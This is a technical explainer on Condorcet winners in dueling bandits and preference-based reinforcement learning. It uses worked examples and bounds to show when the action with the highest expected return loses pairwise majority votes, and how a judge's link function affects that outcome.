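# Condorcet winners in pairwise preference comparisons, and when the optimal action is not one

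## From elections to actions: what a majority winner means in a decision process

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in one-on-one majority votes. The idea comes from the theory of elections, but machine learning researchers also use it to work out what a program should do from people's answers to the question "which of these two do you prefer?" People often find that question easier than giving a score. The program is usually meant to achieve a separate goal, though, most often the highest average reward. The Condorcet winner is frequently the action with the highest average reward, but the two can differ even when everyone answers honestly.

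### Majority winners in elections

The Condorcet winner is named after Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment mathematician and political philosopher. Ramon Llull, a philosopher and theologian, had studied voting methods of this kind in the thirteenth century, but his manuscript disappeared soon after his death and had little influence for the next 500 years.

Suppose that 100 residents of a town must choose between a park, a library and a pool. Forty of them rank the library first, then the park, then the pool. Thirty-five rank the pool first, then the park, then the library. The other twenty-five put the park first, the library second and the pool last. Counting, for each pair, how many residents prefer the row's option to the column's gives this table:

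| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Park** | – | 60 | 65 |
| **Library** | 40 | – | 65 |
| **Pool** | 35 | 35 | – |

The park beats the library 60 to 40 and the pool 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner. But it has the fewest first choices, and the library would win an election in which each resident names one favourite. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other. With other rankings there may be none, because the options can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

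The table records how many residents prefer one option to another, but not how much they care. Someone who barely cares whether the town gets a park or a library counts as much as someone who would use the library every day. Almost all the problems with majority winners in a decision process come from this omission.

### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process models an agent that makes a sequence of choices. At each step the agent observes its state, takes an action and collects a reward. It then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This section uses the notation of Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, in which each episode lasts H steps. A policy π assigns an action to every state and step. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from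 all or part of an episode. Its return f(τ) is normally the sum of its rewards, though Zhang and colleagues allow any function of the trajectory. Returns lie between 0 and a reward bound D.

Because chance is at work, the same action in the same state can lead to a high return on one run and a low one on the next. The usual way to score an action is therefore by its average. The Q-value Q(s, a) of action a in state s, for a given policy, is the expected return from that step onwards if the agent takes a now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy π* has the highest expected return from every state at every step. (Zhang and colleagues have to assume that one exists, because their returns need not be sums. For ordinary summed rewards in a finite process it always does.) The optimal action a* in a state is the one with the largest Q-value when π* governs everything that follows,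 and the value gap of any other action is the amount by which it falls short:

Δ(s, a) = Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a)

A courier at a depot has a parcel to deliver and can take one of three routes. The return is a score from 0 to 20 for the delivery. The motorway gives 20 when it is clear, which happens six times in ten, and 5 when there is a jam. The back road always gives 12. The ferry gives 15 when the boat is in, which happens three times in ten, and 4 otherwise. The expected returns are 14 for the motorway, 12 for the back road and 7.3 for the ferry. The motorway is therefore the optimal action, and the value gaps are 2 for the back road and 6.7 for the ferry.

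If a courier could see a score for each delivery, they could find the best route just by trying each one often enough and averaging its scores. The problem is harder when people can't score a delivery and can only say which of two went better.

### Dueling bandits

The simplest version of that problem has one state and one step. In the ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called "arms", and sees a numerical reward. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the numerical reward with a comparison between two arms. They were motivated by web search, where a click is weak evidence of how good a page of results is in absolute terms, since people tend to click near the top whatever is there. But a search engine can get a usable preference between two ranking methods by mixing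 their results into one list and seeing which method's results attract the clicks.

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case with a finite number K of arms. A preference matrix contains everything the learner could want to know. Its entry p(i, j) is the probability that arm i wins a duel against arm j, and p(j, i) = 1 − p(i, j). They interpret p(i, j) as the fraction of users who prefer i to j. The town's table, divided by 100, is a preference matrix, but the town has already counted its votes, whereas the learner starts without knowing the matrix and sees one noisy duel at a time.

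When rewards are numerical, the best arm is the one with the highest expected reward. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that it is much less obvious what "best" should mean when there is only a matrix of win probabilities. The field's most common answer is the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, report that most work on the problem assumes that a Condorcet winner exists or makes a stronger assumption.

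RUCB, short for Relative Upper Confidence Bound, shows what the assumption does for an algorithm. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, have it keep a tally of wins for every pair of arms. From the tally it works out an optimistic estimate of each win probability, which is the share of duels that i has won against j plus a bonus:

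u(i, j) = wins of i over j / n + √(α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of duels between those two arms so far, t is the number of rounds, and α is a constant above one half. An arm stays in the pool of possible champions as long as all its optimistic estimates are at least one half. RUCB draws a champion at random from this pool, matches it with the arm that has the highest optimistic estimate of beating it, runs the duel and updates the tally. As the duels add up, the bonuses shrink and the arms that lose to another arm drop out, until the Condorcet winner is left to duel against itself. If every arm loses to some other arm, the pool can empty, and RUCB then chooses a champion at random.

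Zoghi and colleagues had a practical reason for assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. Earlier algorithms needed a total order, in which the arms can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. To see how often real problems meet each condition, they took 64 simple ways of ranking web pages, each based on a single feature such as PageRank, and estimated the preference matrix from 4,000 simulated comparisons per pair. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets they drew from the 64 had a Condorcet winner. The chance of a total order fell quickly as the subsets grew, because some of the ranking methods beat one another in cycles. These figures come from one dataset and a model of how people click, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of choice.

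They also argued on principle that if the aim is to suit the users, and most users prefer the Condorcet winner to any given rival when they see both, then it hardly matters how the arms fare in other comparisons. Their measure of regret, the accumulated loss from not having found the best arm yet, follows the same reasoning. It adds up how far the Condorcet winner's probability of beating the arms the algorithm used exceeds one half, so the Condorcet winner is best by definition.

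That argument is fair where majority preference is the goal, but it guarantees nothing about expected reward. In Yue and Joachims's original formulation of the problem, each option has one fixed value, and its chance of beating a rival depends only on the difference between their values, so the option with the highest value is always the Condorcet winner. In a Markov decision process, however, an action's return is drawn afresh each time the action is taken.

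### Actions as candidates, trajectories as votes

In a decision process, each election takes place at one state and one step, and the candidates are the actions available there. For a vote between actions a and b, the learner runs the process twice from that state, once starting with a and once with b, and follows the same policy in both runs from the next step on. A judge, which may be a person, a group or a model, then chooses the better trajectory. Because the later policy is the same, any systematic difference between the trajectories is due to the first action, and any other difference is due to chance.

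A run of this kind is called a rollout, which is an old tool. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) averages the returns of many rollouts to estimate a Q-value.

 

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes methods that decide which of two actions is preferable by starting a rollout with each. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, call dueling bandits essentially the one-state version of learning from preferences, and they handle the general case by running a dueling bandit algorithm in every state. They start at the last step, where nothing follows the action, and pick a winner in each state. Those winners then supply the continuation for the rollouts one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Zhang and colleagues work backwards in the same way, with a version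 of RUCB in each state. Because later winners supply the continuations, a wrong winner in a late state worsens the continuation used in every earlier comparison that can lead there.

The candidates could also be whole policies. The overview chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a popular rule of this kind, under which one policy is preferable to another if a random history from the first wins against a random history from the second at least as often as it loses. The problem is that there are many more policies than actions to compare. With three actions in each of ten states, there are 59,049 policies that fix one action per state, but only three candidates in any one state.

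Zhang and colleagues define the vote between the optimal action and a rival precisely. For a state s at step h, a rival action a and a batch size M, the preference probability is

p(h, s, a; M) = P[ F(a*) > F(a) ]

where F(a*) is the summed return of M independent trajectories that start from s at step h with the optimal action a* and follow π* afterwards, and F(a) is the same sum for M trajectories that start with a and then follow π*. The batch size is the number of trajectories per action that the judge sees at once. With M = 1 the judge compares two single runs. With a larger M the judge compares two sets by their average return, which for sets of equal size comes to the same thing as comparing sums. The optimal action is the Condorcet winner in that state if p(h, s, a; M) is above one half for every rival a. Zhang and colleagues call the excess over one half the probability gap. It is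 a different quantity from the value gap, since one is a difference between probabilities and the other a difference between expected returns.

Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts against the optimal action. Where ties are common, giving each side half a point is fairer. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention this convention, which amounts to breaking ties with a coin toss.

For the courier, with M = 1 and a judge who always picks the delivery with the higher score, the preference matrix is as follows, with the expected returns alongside:

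| | Motorway | Back road | Ferry | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | – | 0.60 | 0.88 | 14 |
| **Back road** | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 12 |
| **Ferry** | 0.12 | 0.30 | – | 7.3 |

The motorway beats the back road whenever the motorway is clear, which has probability 0.6. It beats the ferry whenever it is clear, and also when it is jammed but the ferry is not running, so it wins that comparison with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The optimal action here is therefore the Condorcet winner, but the calculation did not use the value gap of 2 between the motorway and the back road. If a clear motorway scored 13 instead of 20, the motorway would still beat the back road with probability 0.6, but its expected return would be 9.8, compared with 12 for the back road.

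### From a difference in return to a vote

Unlike the courier's judge, real judges make mistakes, and they make more when two outcomes are close. A link function σ describes this by mapping x, the first trajectory's return minus the second's, to the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. Yue and Joachims require σ to increase with x and to treat the two trajectories alike, so that σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x) and therefore σ(0) = 1/2.

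Three forms matter most. Zhang and colleagues use the step link, which is 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, and so describes a judge who always picks the higher return. The linear link comes from Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, who write it for utilities between 0 and 1. For returns between 0 and D it becomes σ(x) = 1/2 + x/(2D). The logistic link is

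σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γx))

where the sharpness γ, a positive number, sets how noisy the judge is. As γ grows the curve approaches the step link, and as γ falls towards zero every vote becomes a coin toss.

The preference model with a logistic link, called the Bradley–Terry model, is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This family of methods learns a reward function from people's comparisons, and developers use it to train language models. *RENEW* (2026) gives the model in its usual form, the logistic function of the first trajectory's reward minus the second's. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the difference by a positive factor β, which plays the same role as γ. Zhang and colleagues print the formula with the sign in the exponent reversed, which would make the batch with the higher average return less likely to win. This looks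 like a slip, and it doesn't affect their results, which rely on the step link.

With a link function in place, the preference probability is the average of σ over everything that chance may do. The courier's motorway and back road differ by 8 points when the motorway is clear and by −7 when it is jammed, so the motorway's chance of winning a vote is 0.6 × σ(8) + 0.4 × σ(−7):

| Link function | Vote share when clear | Vote share when jammed | Preference probability |
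|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Linear, D = 20 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0009 | 0.60 |
| Logistic, γ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Votes on the same two actions can therefore differ for two reasons. The outcomes of the actions may depend on chance, so a perfectly consistent judge may vote differently on Monday, when the motorway is clear, than on Tuesday, when it is jammed. The judging may also vary, so that the same pair of trajectories gets different answers, either because a single judge wavers or because several judges want different things. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines the Condorcet winner for preferences pooled from several evaluators, where a probability of 0.6 can mean that six evaluators in ten firmly prefer one option and four firmly prefer the other.

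These reasons can produce the same preference matrix. Yue, Broder and colleagues describe a model in which each option's quality is a random draw from a bell curve and the better draw always wins. The win probabilities depend smoothly on the difference between the two averages, exactly as they would if the qualities were fixed and the judge were noisy. Ailon and colleagues model both kinds of randomness by first drawing a utility for each option and then having the user make a noisy choice between the two. For simplicity, they encourage readers to imagine that the utilities always equal their averages. This doesn't change the win probabilities because their link is linear. With a step link, however, it would turn every vote into a comparison of expected returns, and the optimal action could never lose.

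Whether the optimal action is a Condorcet winner depends on how "optimal" is defined. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which deals with choosing a response in a given context, defines the optimal choice as the Condorcet winner wherever one exists, so the two match by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead define the optimal action as the one with the highest expected return, independently of the votes. Whether that action wins the votes then depends on the process, the judge and the batch size.

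## A rare large reward: the best action loses nine comparisons in ten

Even when the judge never makes a mistake, the better action can produce the worse trajectory in most comparisons, and a process with two steps and two actions is enough to show this. The result contradicts a reasonable intuition, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) states for whole policies, that if people prefer one trajectory to another, the policy that produced it is likely to have the higher value.

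### The two-step example

Zhang and colleagues start the process in a state with two actions. Action a1 leads with probability 1/D to a state that pays D, and otherwise to a state that pays 1 − ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. Action a2 always leads to a state that pays 1. Nothing else happens, so these payments are the returns. The expected return of a1 is

D × (1/D) + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε) = 1 + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε)

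This is more than 1, so a1 is the optimal action. But if the judge sees one trajectory from each action and always picks the higher return, a1 wins only when it yields D, which has probability 1/D. Zhang and colleagues assume D is greater than 2, so this probability is below one half.

With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, a1 pays 10 one time in ten and 0.9 the rest of the time, so its expected return is 1.81. In a typical 100 runs of each action, a1 would return a total of 181 and a2 a total of 100, yet a2 would win 90 of the 100 comparisons. A larger D makes the mismatch worse. At D = 1,000, a1's expected return rises slightly, to 1.90, but it wins only one comparison in a thousand.

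Xu and colleagues had already given an example where the two averages differ by a larger factor. One policy has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the other always has a reward of 0.01. The first policy's average reward is ten times as high, but it too wins only one comparison in ten. They concluded that preferences between trajectories might not reflect the true relation between policies, so they assumed that, for any two policies, the better one's chance of winning exceeds one half by at least a fixed positive multiple of the difference in their average rewards. This rules out their example, where the better policy wins less than half the time. The assumption is a reasonable way to get a theorem, but someone who sees only the votes cannot check it.

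### Mean against median

Let X be the return of a trajectory that starts with the optimal action minus the return of one that starts with a rival. The mean of X is the value gap Δ, which is positive by definition. A noiseless judge votes for the optimal action whenever X is above zero, so the preference probability is P(X > 0), which exceeds one half exactly when the median of X is positive. The optimal action therefore loses most comparisons with the rival if the median of X is negative, even though the mean is positive.

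In the two-step example with D = 10, X is 9 one time in ten and −0.1 nine times in ten. Its mean is 0.81 and its median is −0.1. Raising the jackpot from 10 to 10,000 would greatly increase the mean but leave the median unchanged.

Medical statisticians use the same probability to compare treatments. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (Gasparyan, Folkvaljon et al., 2019) defines a treatment's "win probability" as the chance that a patient who receives it does better than an independent patient on placebo, and notes its link with the median of the difference. The paper counts it as an advantage that the method needs only an ordering of outcomes. In a heart failure trial, doctors can agree that death is worse than a hospital stay without agreeing on how many stays equal one death. If returns could only be ranked in this way, expected return would be undefined and the majority could not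 conflict with it. The conflict arises because the goal in a Markov decision process depends on the sizes of the returns, which a noiseless vote ignores.

Majority voting is too cautious in the jackpot example, but it can also favor too much risk when the rare outcome is a disaster. Suppose that one action pays 1.1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, while the other always pays 1. (Adding 20 to every return would put them all between 0 and D without changing any vote or value gap.) The risky action wins 95% of comparisons, but its expected return is only 1.045 − 1 = 0.045, so the safe action is far better. In both examples, the majority favors the action that is usually better by 0.1, even though the other action is better by many times that amount in the rare case.

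There is a limit to how badly the optimal action can do. Since returns lie between 0 and D, X can never be more than D, and so its mean can be at most D × P(X > 0). Rearranging gives

P(X > 0) ≥ Δ / D

The right-hand side is 0.081 for the two-step example and 0.09 for Xu and colleagues' policies, and the actual vote share is 0.10 in both. Both examples are therefore close to the worst case for a value gap of that size. The inequality also implies that an action always beats a rival if its value is higher by more than D/2. With a smaller gap, following the majority can give up almost half the reward bound. For example, an action that yields D with probability 0.49 and nothing otherwise loses to any tiny guaranteed reward. These limits follow from elementary arithmetic and do not come from either paper.

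### When symmetry makes them agree

If X is symmetric about its mean Δ, its median is also Δ, and X is as likely to be at or below 0 as at or above 2Δ. These two events can't happen together, so each has a probability of at most one half. The optimal action therefore never loses the vote, and it wins outright if X has some chance of falling between 0 and 2Δ.

If the returns of both actions follow normal distributions, so does X, and the action with the higher mean always wins the vote. Gasparyan and colleagues calculate that a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 beats one with mean 0 and variance 1 with probability 0.76. Raising the first distribution's variance to 4 lowers the probability to 0.67. Greater variance makes the vote closer but can't reverse the result.

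The returns don't have to be symmetric for the better action to win most comparisons. It is enough that the two return distributions have the same shape, with one shifted upwards. Suppose two actions each have a one-in-ten chance of paying 10, drawn separately, and the first also pays an extra 1 every time. Both distributions are very lopsided, but the first action loses only when it doesn't pay the 10 and the second does, so it wins 91% of comparisons.

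Standard models of human preference imply this kind of agreement. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) gives each item a fixed utility and adds independent noise from the same distribution for every item, so an item wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher utility. This suits fixed items judged by a person whose judgement wavers. It is much less safe for actions in a decision process, because changing the action can change the shape of the return distribution as well as its position. In the two-step example, one action is a lottery and the other involves no chance.

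In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) trace the problem to asymmetric randomness, using two examples. In the first, one policy always gets a reward of 1. The other gets 2 with probability ε, and otherwise takes a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The gamble averages 1, so the second policy is better by ε. But it wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, which exceeds one half only when ε is greater than 3/8. At ε = 0.25, it is 25% better on average but wins only 40% of the time. The second example replaces the gamble with an even chance of 2 or 0, which has the same mean. The better policy then wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5ε, which is above one half for every positive ε. The new gamble is still random, but its two outcomes are equally likely and equally far from 1.

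If nothing in the process is random, X always equals Δ and a noiseless judge is always right. Xu and colleagues include deterministic transitions among the cases that satisfy their assumption, but the policy has to be deterministic too. When a language model writes a reply, the transitions are deterministic because the next state is just the text so far plus the newest piece. But the model normally picks each piece at random, and the quality of the whole reply can vary a good deal between attempts.

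### A condition from Cantelli's inequality

A condition less demanding than exact symmetry uses only the value gap and s, the standard deviation of X. Because the two trajectories are independent, s² is the variance of the optimal action's return plus the variance of the rival's.

Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean on one side. For any Z with mean 0 and variance 1, and any v ≥ 0,

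P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a one-line proof. Whenever Z ≥ v, the ratio (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability that Z ≥ v is therefore at most the average of that square, which is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²).

Their paper is about probability in general, but applying the inequality to actions takes only one more step. Let Z = (Δ − X)/s, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The optimal action fails to win when X ≤ 0, which is the same as Z ≥ Δ/s. Hence

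P(X > 0) ≥ Δ² / (Δ² + s²)

The right-hand side is above one half whenever Δ > s, so the optimal action beats a rival if the value gap between them is larger than the standard deviation of the difference in return. If this holds for every rival in the state, the optimal action is the Condorcet winner there. The same result follows from the fact that the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. If the mean is more than one standard deviation above zero, the median must also be above zero.

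The table applies the condition to the examples so far, including the courier from the previous section, whose best route was the motorway. Each row compares the optimal action with one rival.

| Optimal action and rival | Value gap Δ | Standard deviation s | Median of X | Optimal action's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0.9, against a sure 1 | 0.81 | 2.73 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 or 0, against a sure 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
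| A sure 1, against 1.1 or −20 | 0.955 | 4.60 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Motorway, against back road | 2 | 7.35 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Motorway, against ferry | 6.7 | 8.91 | 5 | 0.88 |

None of the five pairs meets the condition, yet the motorway wins both its votes. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so failing it is weak evidence about which action will win. Still, nobody can improve the threshold using the mean and standard deviation alone. For example, an action that pays 3 with probability 0.49 and 0.99 otherwise has a mean about 97% of a standard deviation above a sure payoff of 1, yet it loses 51% of the time. Ion and colleagues prove tighter inequalities for distributions with a single peak, but distributions with rare jackpots or disasters tend to have two peaks.

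The condition helps explain why the problem may not show up in experiments. Zhang and Ying trained simulated robots with noisy judges, and comparing one pair of trajectories at a time seemed to be enough. They suggest that either the tasks had little noise in their rewards or the policies were still far from optimal. Both explanations fit the condition, since low noise means a small s and a poor policy leaves room for a large Δ. If they are right, the problem is most likely to appear late in training, when the remaining choices are between policies of similar value.

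### Why more comparisons don't help

Collecting more votes normally protects against bad luck. In the two-step example with D = 10, a1 needs luck to win at all, so more votes hurt it. The chance that a1 comes out ahead in a majority of independent comparisons falls quickly:

| Number of comparisons | Chance that a1 wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% |

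A learner that picks the majority winner is most likely to choose the best action after a single comparison. As comparisons accumulate, it becomes more likely to choose the wrong action.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also settles on a2 quickly. It chooses an action once that action's observed share of wins against every rival, minus a margin for error, is at least one half. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of duels. Because a2 wins 90% of the time, the margin only has to fall to 0.4. If a2 won 60% of the time, the margin would have to fall to 0.1, which takes about sixteen times as many duels. The vote is lopsided because the jackpot is rare, though most people would take it as reassurance about the result. Zhang and colleagues ran their algorithm on a version of this process with D = 10, and it settled on a sub-optimal policy even when the judge saw two or four trajectories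 per action in each comparison. Their guarantee of finding the optimal policy applies only to batches large enough to make the optimal action the Condorcet winner.

A cleverer way of counting the votes wouldn't solve the problem either. If the jackpot were 1.5 instead of 10, the expected return of a1 would be 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96, and a2 would be the optimal action. (The two actions are equally good when the jackpot is 1.9.) But 1.5 and 10 are both more than 1, so a noiseless judge's answers would be the same in both cases, and even a learner that knew all the transition probabilities could not tell the cases apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that noiseless comparisons of trajectories reveal only ordinal information about rewards (their order, not their size). *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026)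 still uses this setting. Its learner never observes a reward, and its noiseless labels record only which of two trajectories did better from a given time on, or that they tied.

Zhang and colleagues go further and write that the optimal policy must be the Condorcet winner for *any* comparison-based algorithm to identify it. That is true for algorithms that look for a majority winner and, in this example, for every algorithm that has only noiseless votes on single trajectories, but it is too strong as a general rule. A judge whose mistakes follow a known logistic curve errs more often when two returns are close, so a learner could infer the size of the difference from the error rate and use it to estimate the rewards themselves.

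## A noisy judge: why the shape of the link function matters

Real judges err more often when two outcomes are close, so their votes carry some information about how far apart the outcomes are, which a noiseless judge's votes do not. Whether this information is enough for the optimal action to win depends on the link function σ.

As before, X is the optimal action's return minus the rival's in one comparison, and the preference probability is the average of the link function over X:

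p = E[σ(X)]

The judge's margin is g(x) = σ(x) − 1/2, which is zero when the returns are equal and changes sign when the trajectories swap places. The optimal action wins the vote if E[g(X)] is positive, but it is optimal because E[X] is positive, and the two averages can have different signs.

### Linear links

With the linear link, σ(x) = 1/2 + x/(2D), they always have the same sign. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

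p = 1/2 + E[X]/(2D) = 1/2 + Δ/(2D)

With a linear judge, the optimal action is always the Condorcet winner, however skewed the returns are, because its value gap Δ over every rival is positive. In the two-step example, a1 returns 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, while a2 always returns 1, so the gap is 0.81. a1 gets 10% of the votes from a noiseless judge and 54.05% from a linear one. Each vote from a linear judge is in effect a very noisy measurement of the difference in return, so counting votes serves the same purpose as averaging returns.

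*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) bases its theoretical guarantee on this link. The link can cover only a limited range of differences, because a straight line eventually leaves the interval between 0 and 1, so the line must be flatter when the reward bound is larger. With a jackpot of 1,000 that comes one time in a thousand, the value gap is still about 0.9, but a1 wins only 50.045% of votes. The number of comparisons needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a learner would need about 8,000 times as many as with a jackpot of 10.

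No other shape of link gives the same guarantee. To see why, compare a sure payment r with a gamble that pays r + u with probability q and r − v otherwise. When q = v/(u + v), the two have the same expected return, and the gamble's margin in the vote is

[uv/(u + v)] × [g(u)/u − g(v)/v]

If the second bracket isn't zero, one option wins the vote although neither is better. A slight change in q then makes the winner the worse option without changing the result. Ruling this out for every process requires g(x)/x, the margin the judge gives per unit of return, to be the same for all differences below D, which makes the link a straight line.

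### Certain outcomes

If X is not random, it always equals Δ, and the shape of the link does not matter. The preference probability is then σ(Δ), which is above one half for any increasing link because Δ is positive and σ(0) is one half.

Xu and colleagues prove a proposition with two cases that correspond to these results. In the first, the judge's margin is a fixed multiple of the difference in return, which is the linear link, and their proof also uses the linearity of averages. In the second, the transitions are deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability, 1/2 + c, whatever the size of the difference. A logistic judge doesn't fit the second case, but with deterministic outcomes the optimal action beats its rivals under that judge too.

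The judge in the second case also shows that noise alone does not help when outcomes are random. Suppose the judge in the two-step example is wrong one time in five, however large the difference. Then a1 wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of comparisons. This is more than the 10% it wins without noise, but no fixed error rate below one half can raise it to 50%. Noise helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes on large differences than on small ones.

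### A logistic judge

A logistic judge, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−γx)), does make fewer mistakes on large differences. In the two-step example, X is 9 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise, so

p = 0.1 × σ(9) + 0.9 × σ(−0.1)

The table gives the result for several values of the sharpness γ, along with how often the judge is right about each kind of pair.

| Sharpness γ | Prefers 1 to 0.9 | Prefers 10 to 1 | a1's share of votes |
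|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 52.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 71.1% | 51.9% |
| 0.4 | 51.0% | 97.3% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 99.99% | 52.8% |
| 2.23 | 55.6% | almost 100% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 73.1% | almost 100% | 34.2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10.0% |

A more accurate judge can make a correct majority incorrect. The judge gets better at both kinds of comparison from each row to the next, but the majority gets worse once γ is above about 0.4 and is wrong once γ is above 2.23.

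This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. At γ = 1 the judge already recognises the jackpot almost every time, so raising γ adds almost nothing to a1's votes there. It can still add to a2's votes in the other nine comparisons out of ten, where a2 is better by 0.1. The jackpot adds at most 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 to a1's margin, and the common case subtracts 0.9 × g(0.1). These are equal when the judge prefers 1 to 0.9 five times in nine, which happens at γ = 10 ln 1.25, or about 2.23. A jackpot of 10,000 would not change this value, even though a1's expected return would then be about 1,000.

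A logistic judge's margin per unit of return always shrinks as the difference in return grows. At γ = 1 it is about 0.25 for a difference of 0.1 and about 0.056 for a difference of 9. This counts against any action whose advantage is rare but large, including avoiding a disaster. In the earlier example of a sure 1 against a gamble that usually pays 1.1 but pays −20 one time in twenty, the safe action wins 50.1% of votes at γ = 1 and loses its majority once γ is above about 1.05.

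For small γ, the curve is almost straight over the range that matters, and p is close to 1/2 + γΔ/4. A sufficient condition for the optimal action to win follows from comparing the curve with this line. For positive x, g(x) falls short of γx/4 by at most γ³x³/48, and for negative x it is never below γx/4. Hence the optimal action wins whenever

γ² < 12Δ / E[X₊³]

where X₊ is X when X is positive and zero otherwise. In the two-step example the condition holds for γ below 0.37, well short of the true limit of 2.23, so it is a cautious test. It does show that for any process there is some level of logistic noise at which the majority is right in every state. But that noise is expensive. At γ = 0.01 the learner needs about 185 times as many comparisons as at γ = 1 to detect that a1 is ahead.

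Whether γ is small depends on the scale of the returns, because the formula uses only the product of γ and the returns. If γD is 1, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of possible differences, and a rough calculation suggests that following the majority between two actions can lose at most 2% of the reward bound. In the two-step example, γD is 10 when γ is 1, and the majority starts to favor the wrong action when γD is about 22.

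### An assumption about policies

Xu and colleagues avoid choosing a link function by making the assumption about votes that the previous section gave in words. Let v₁(s) and v₂(s) be the expected returns of two policies from state s, and let φ(s) be the first policy's probability of winning a comparison from there, minus one half. Their Assumption 1 is that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever v₁(s) is larger than v₂(s),

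φ(s) ≥ C₀ × (v₁(s) − v₂(s))

The best policy is then also the Condorcet winner among policies. With a linear link, the two sides are equal when C₀ = 1/(2D). A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so for these the assumption means that the better policy always wins the vote, and C₀ can be the smallest ratio of margin to value gap. The size of C₀ affects how many comparisons the learner needs.

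Their algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), is the backward method from the first section, run with a simulator that can start the process in any state. The assumption provides a way to control the errors. To get within ε of the best expected return over H steps, PPS uses the bandit algorithm to find an action that loses to no other by a margin of more than C₀ε/H. By the assumption, that action's expected return is within ε/H of the best available, given the policy already chosen for later steps. The losses from the H steps then add up to at most ε.

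With an efficient bandit algorithm, which also needs the margins to be consistent across policies of different value, the number of comparisons is of order

(H²SA/ε²) × log(S/δ)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the allowed probability of failure. For 20 states, 5 steps, 3 actions and ε = 0.1 (on a scale where the best possible return is 1), H²SA/ε² is 150,000, before the logarithm and any constants. Xu and colleagues give a lower bound of order SA/ε², which is 6,000 in this case, so PPS might be improved by a factor of up to about H². The formula treats C₀ as a constant, but halving it quadruples the number of comparisons. A second algorithm, PEPS, drops the simulator and learns to reach each state by giving itself an artificial reward for arriving there. One version of it needs the same order of comparisons as PPS, though more steps in the environment.

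Xu and colleagues remark that their assumption holds under many models of comparison, including Bradley–Terry. This is true if the model applies to the policies' values, so that the first policy wins with probability σ(v₁(s) − v₂(s)). On returns between 0 and 1 with γ = 1, the assumption then holds with C₀ = σ(1) − 1/2, or about 0.23. But in their setting the judge compares two random trajectories. If the Bradley–Terry model applies to those, the winning probability is the average of σ over the difference in their returns, and the assumption can fail. It fails in the two-step example at γ = 10, where a1 has the higher value but wins only 34.2% of comparisons.

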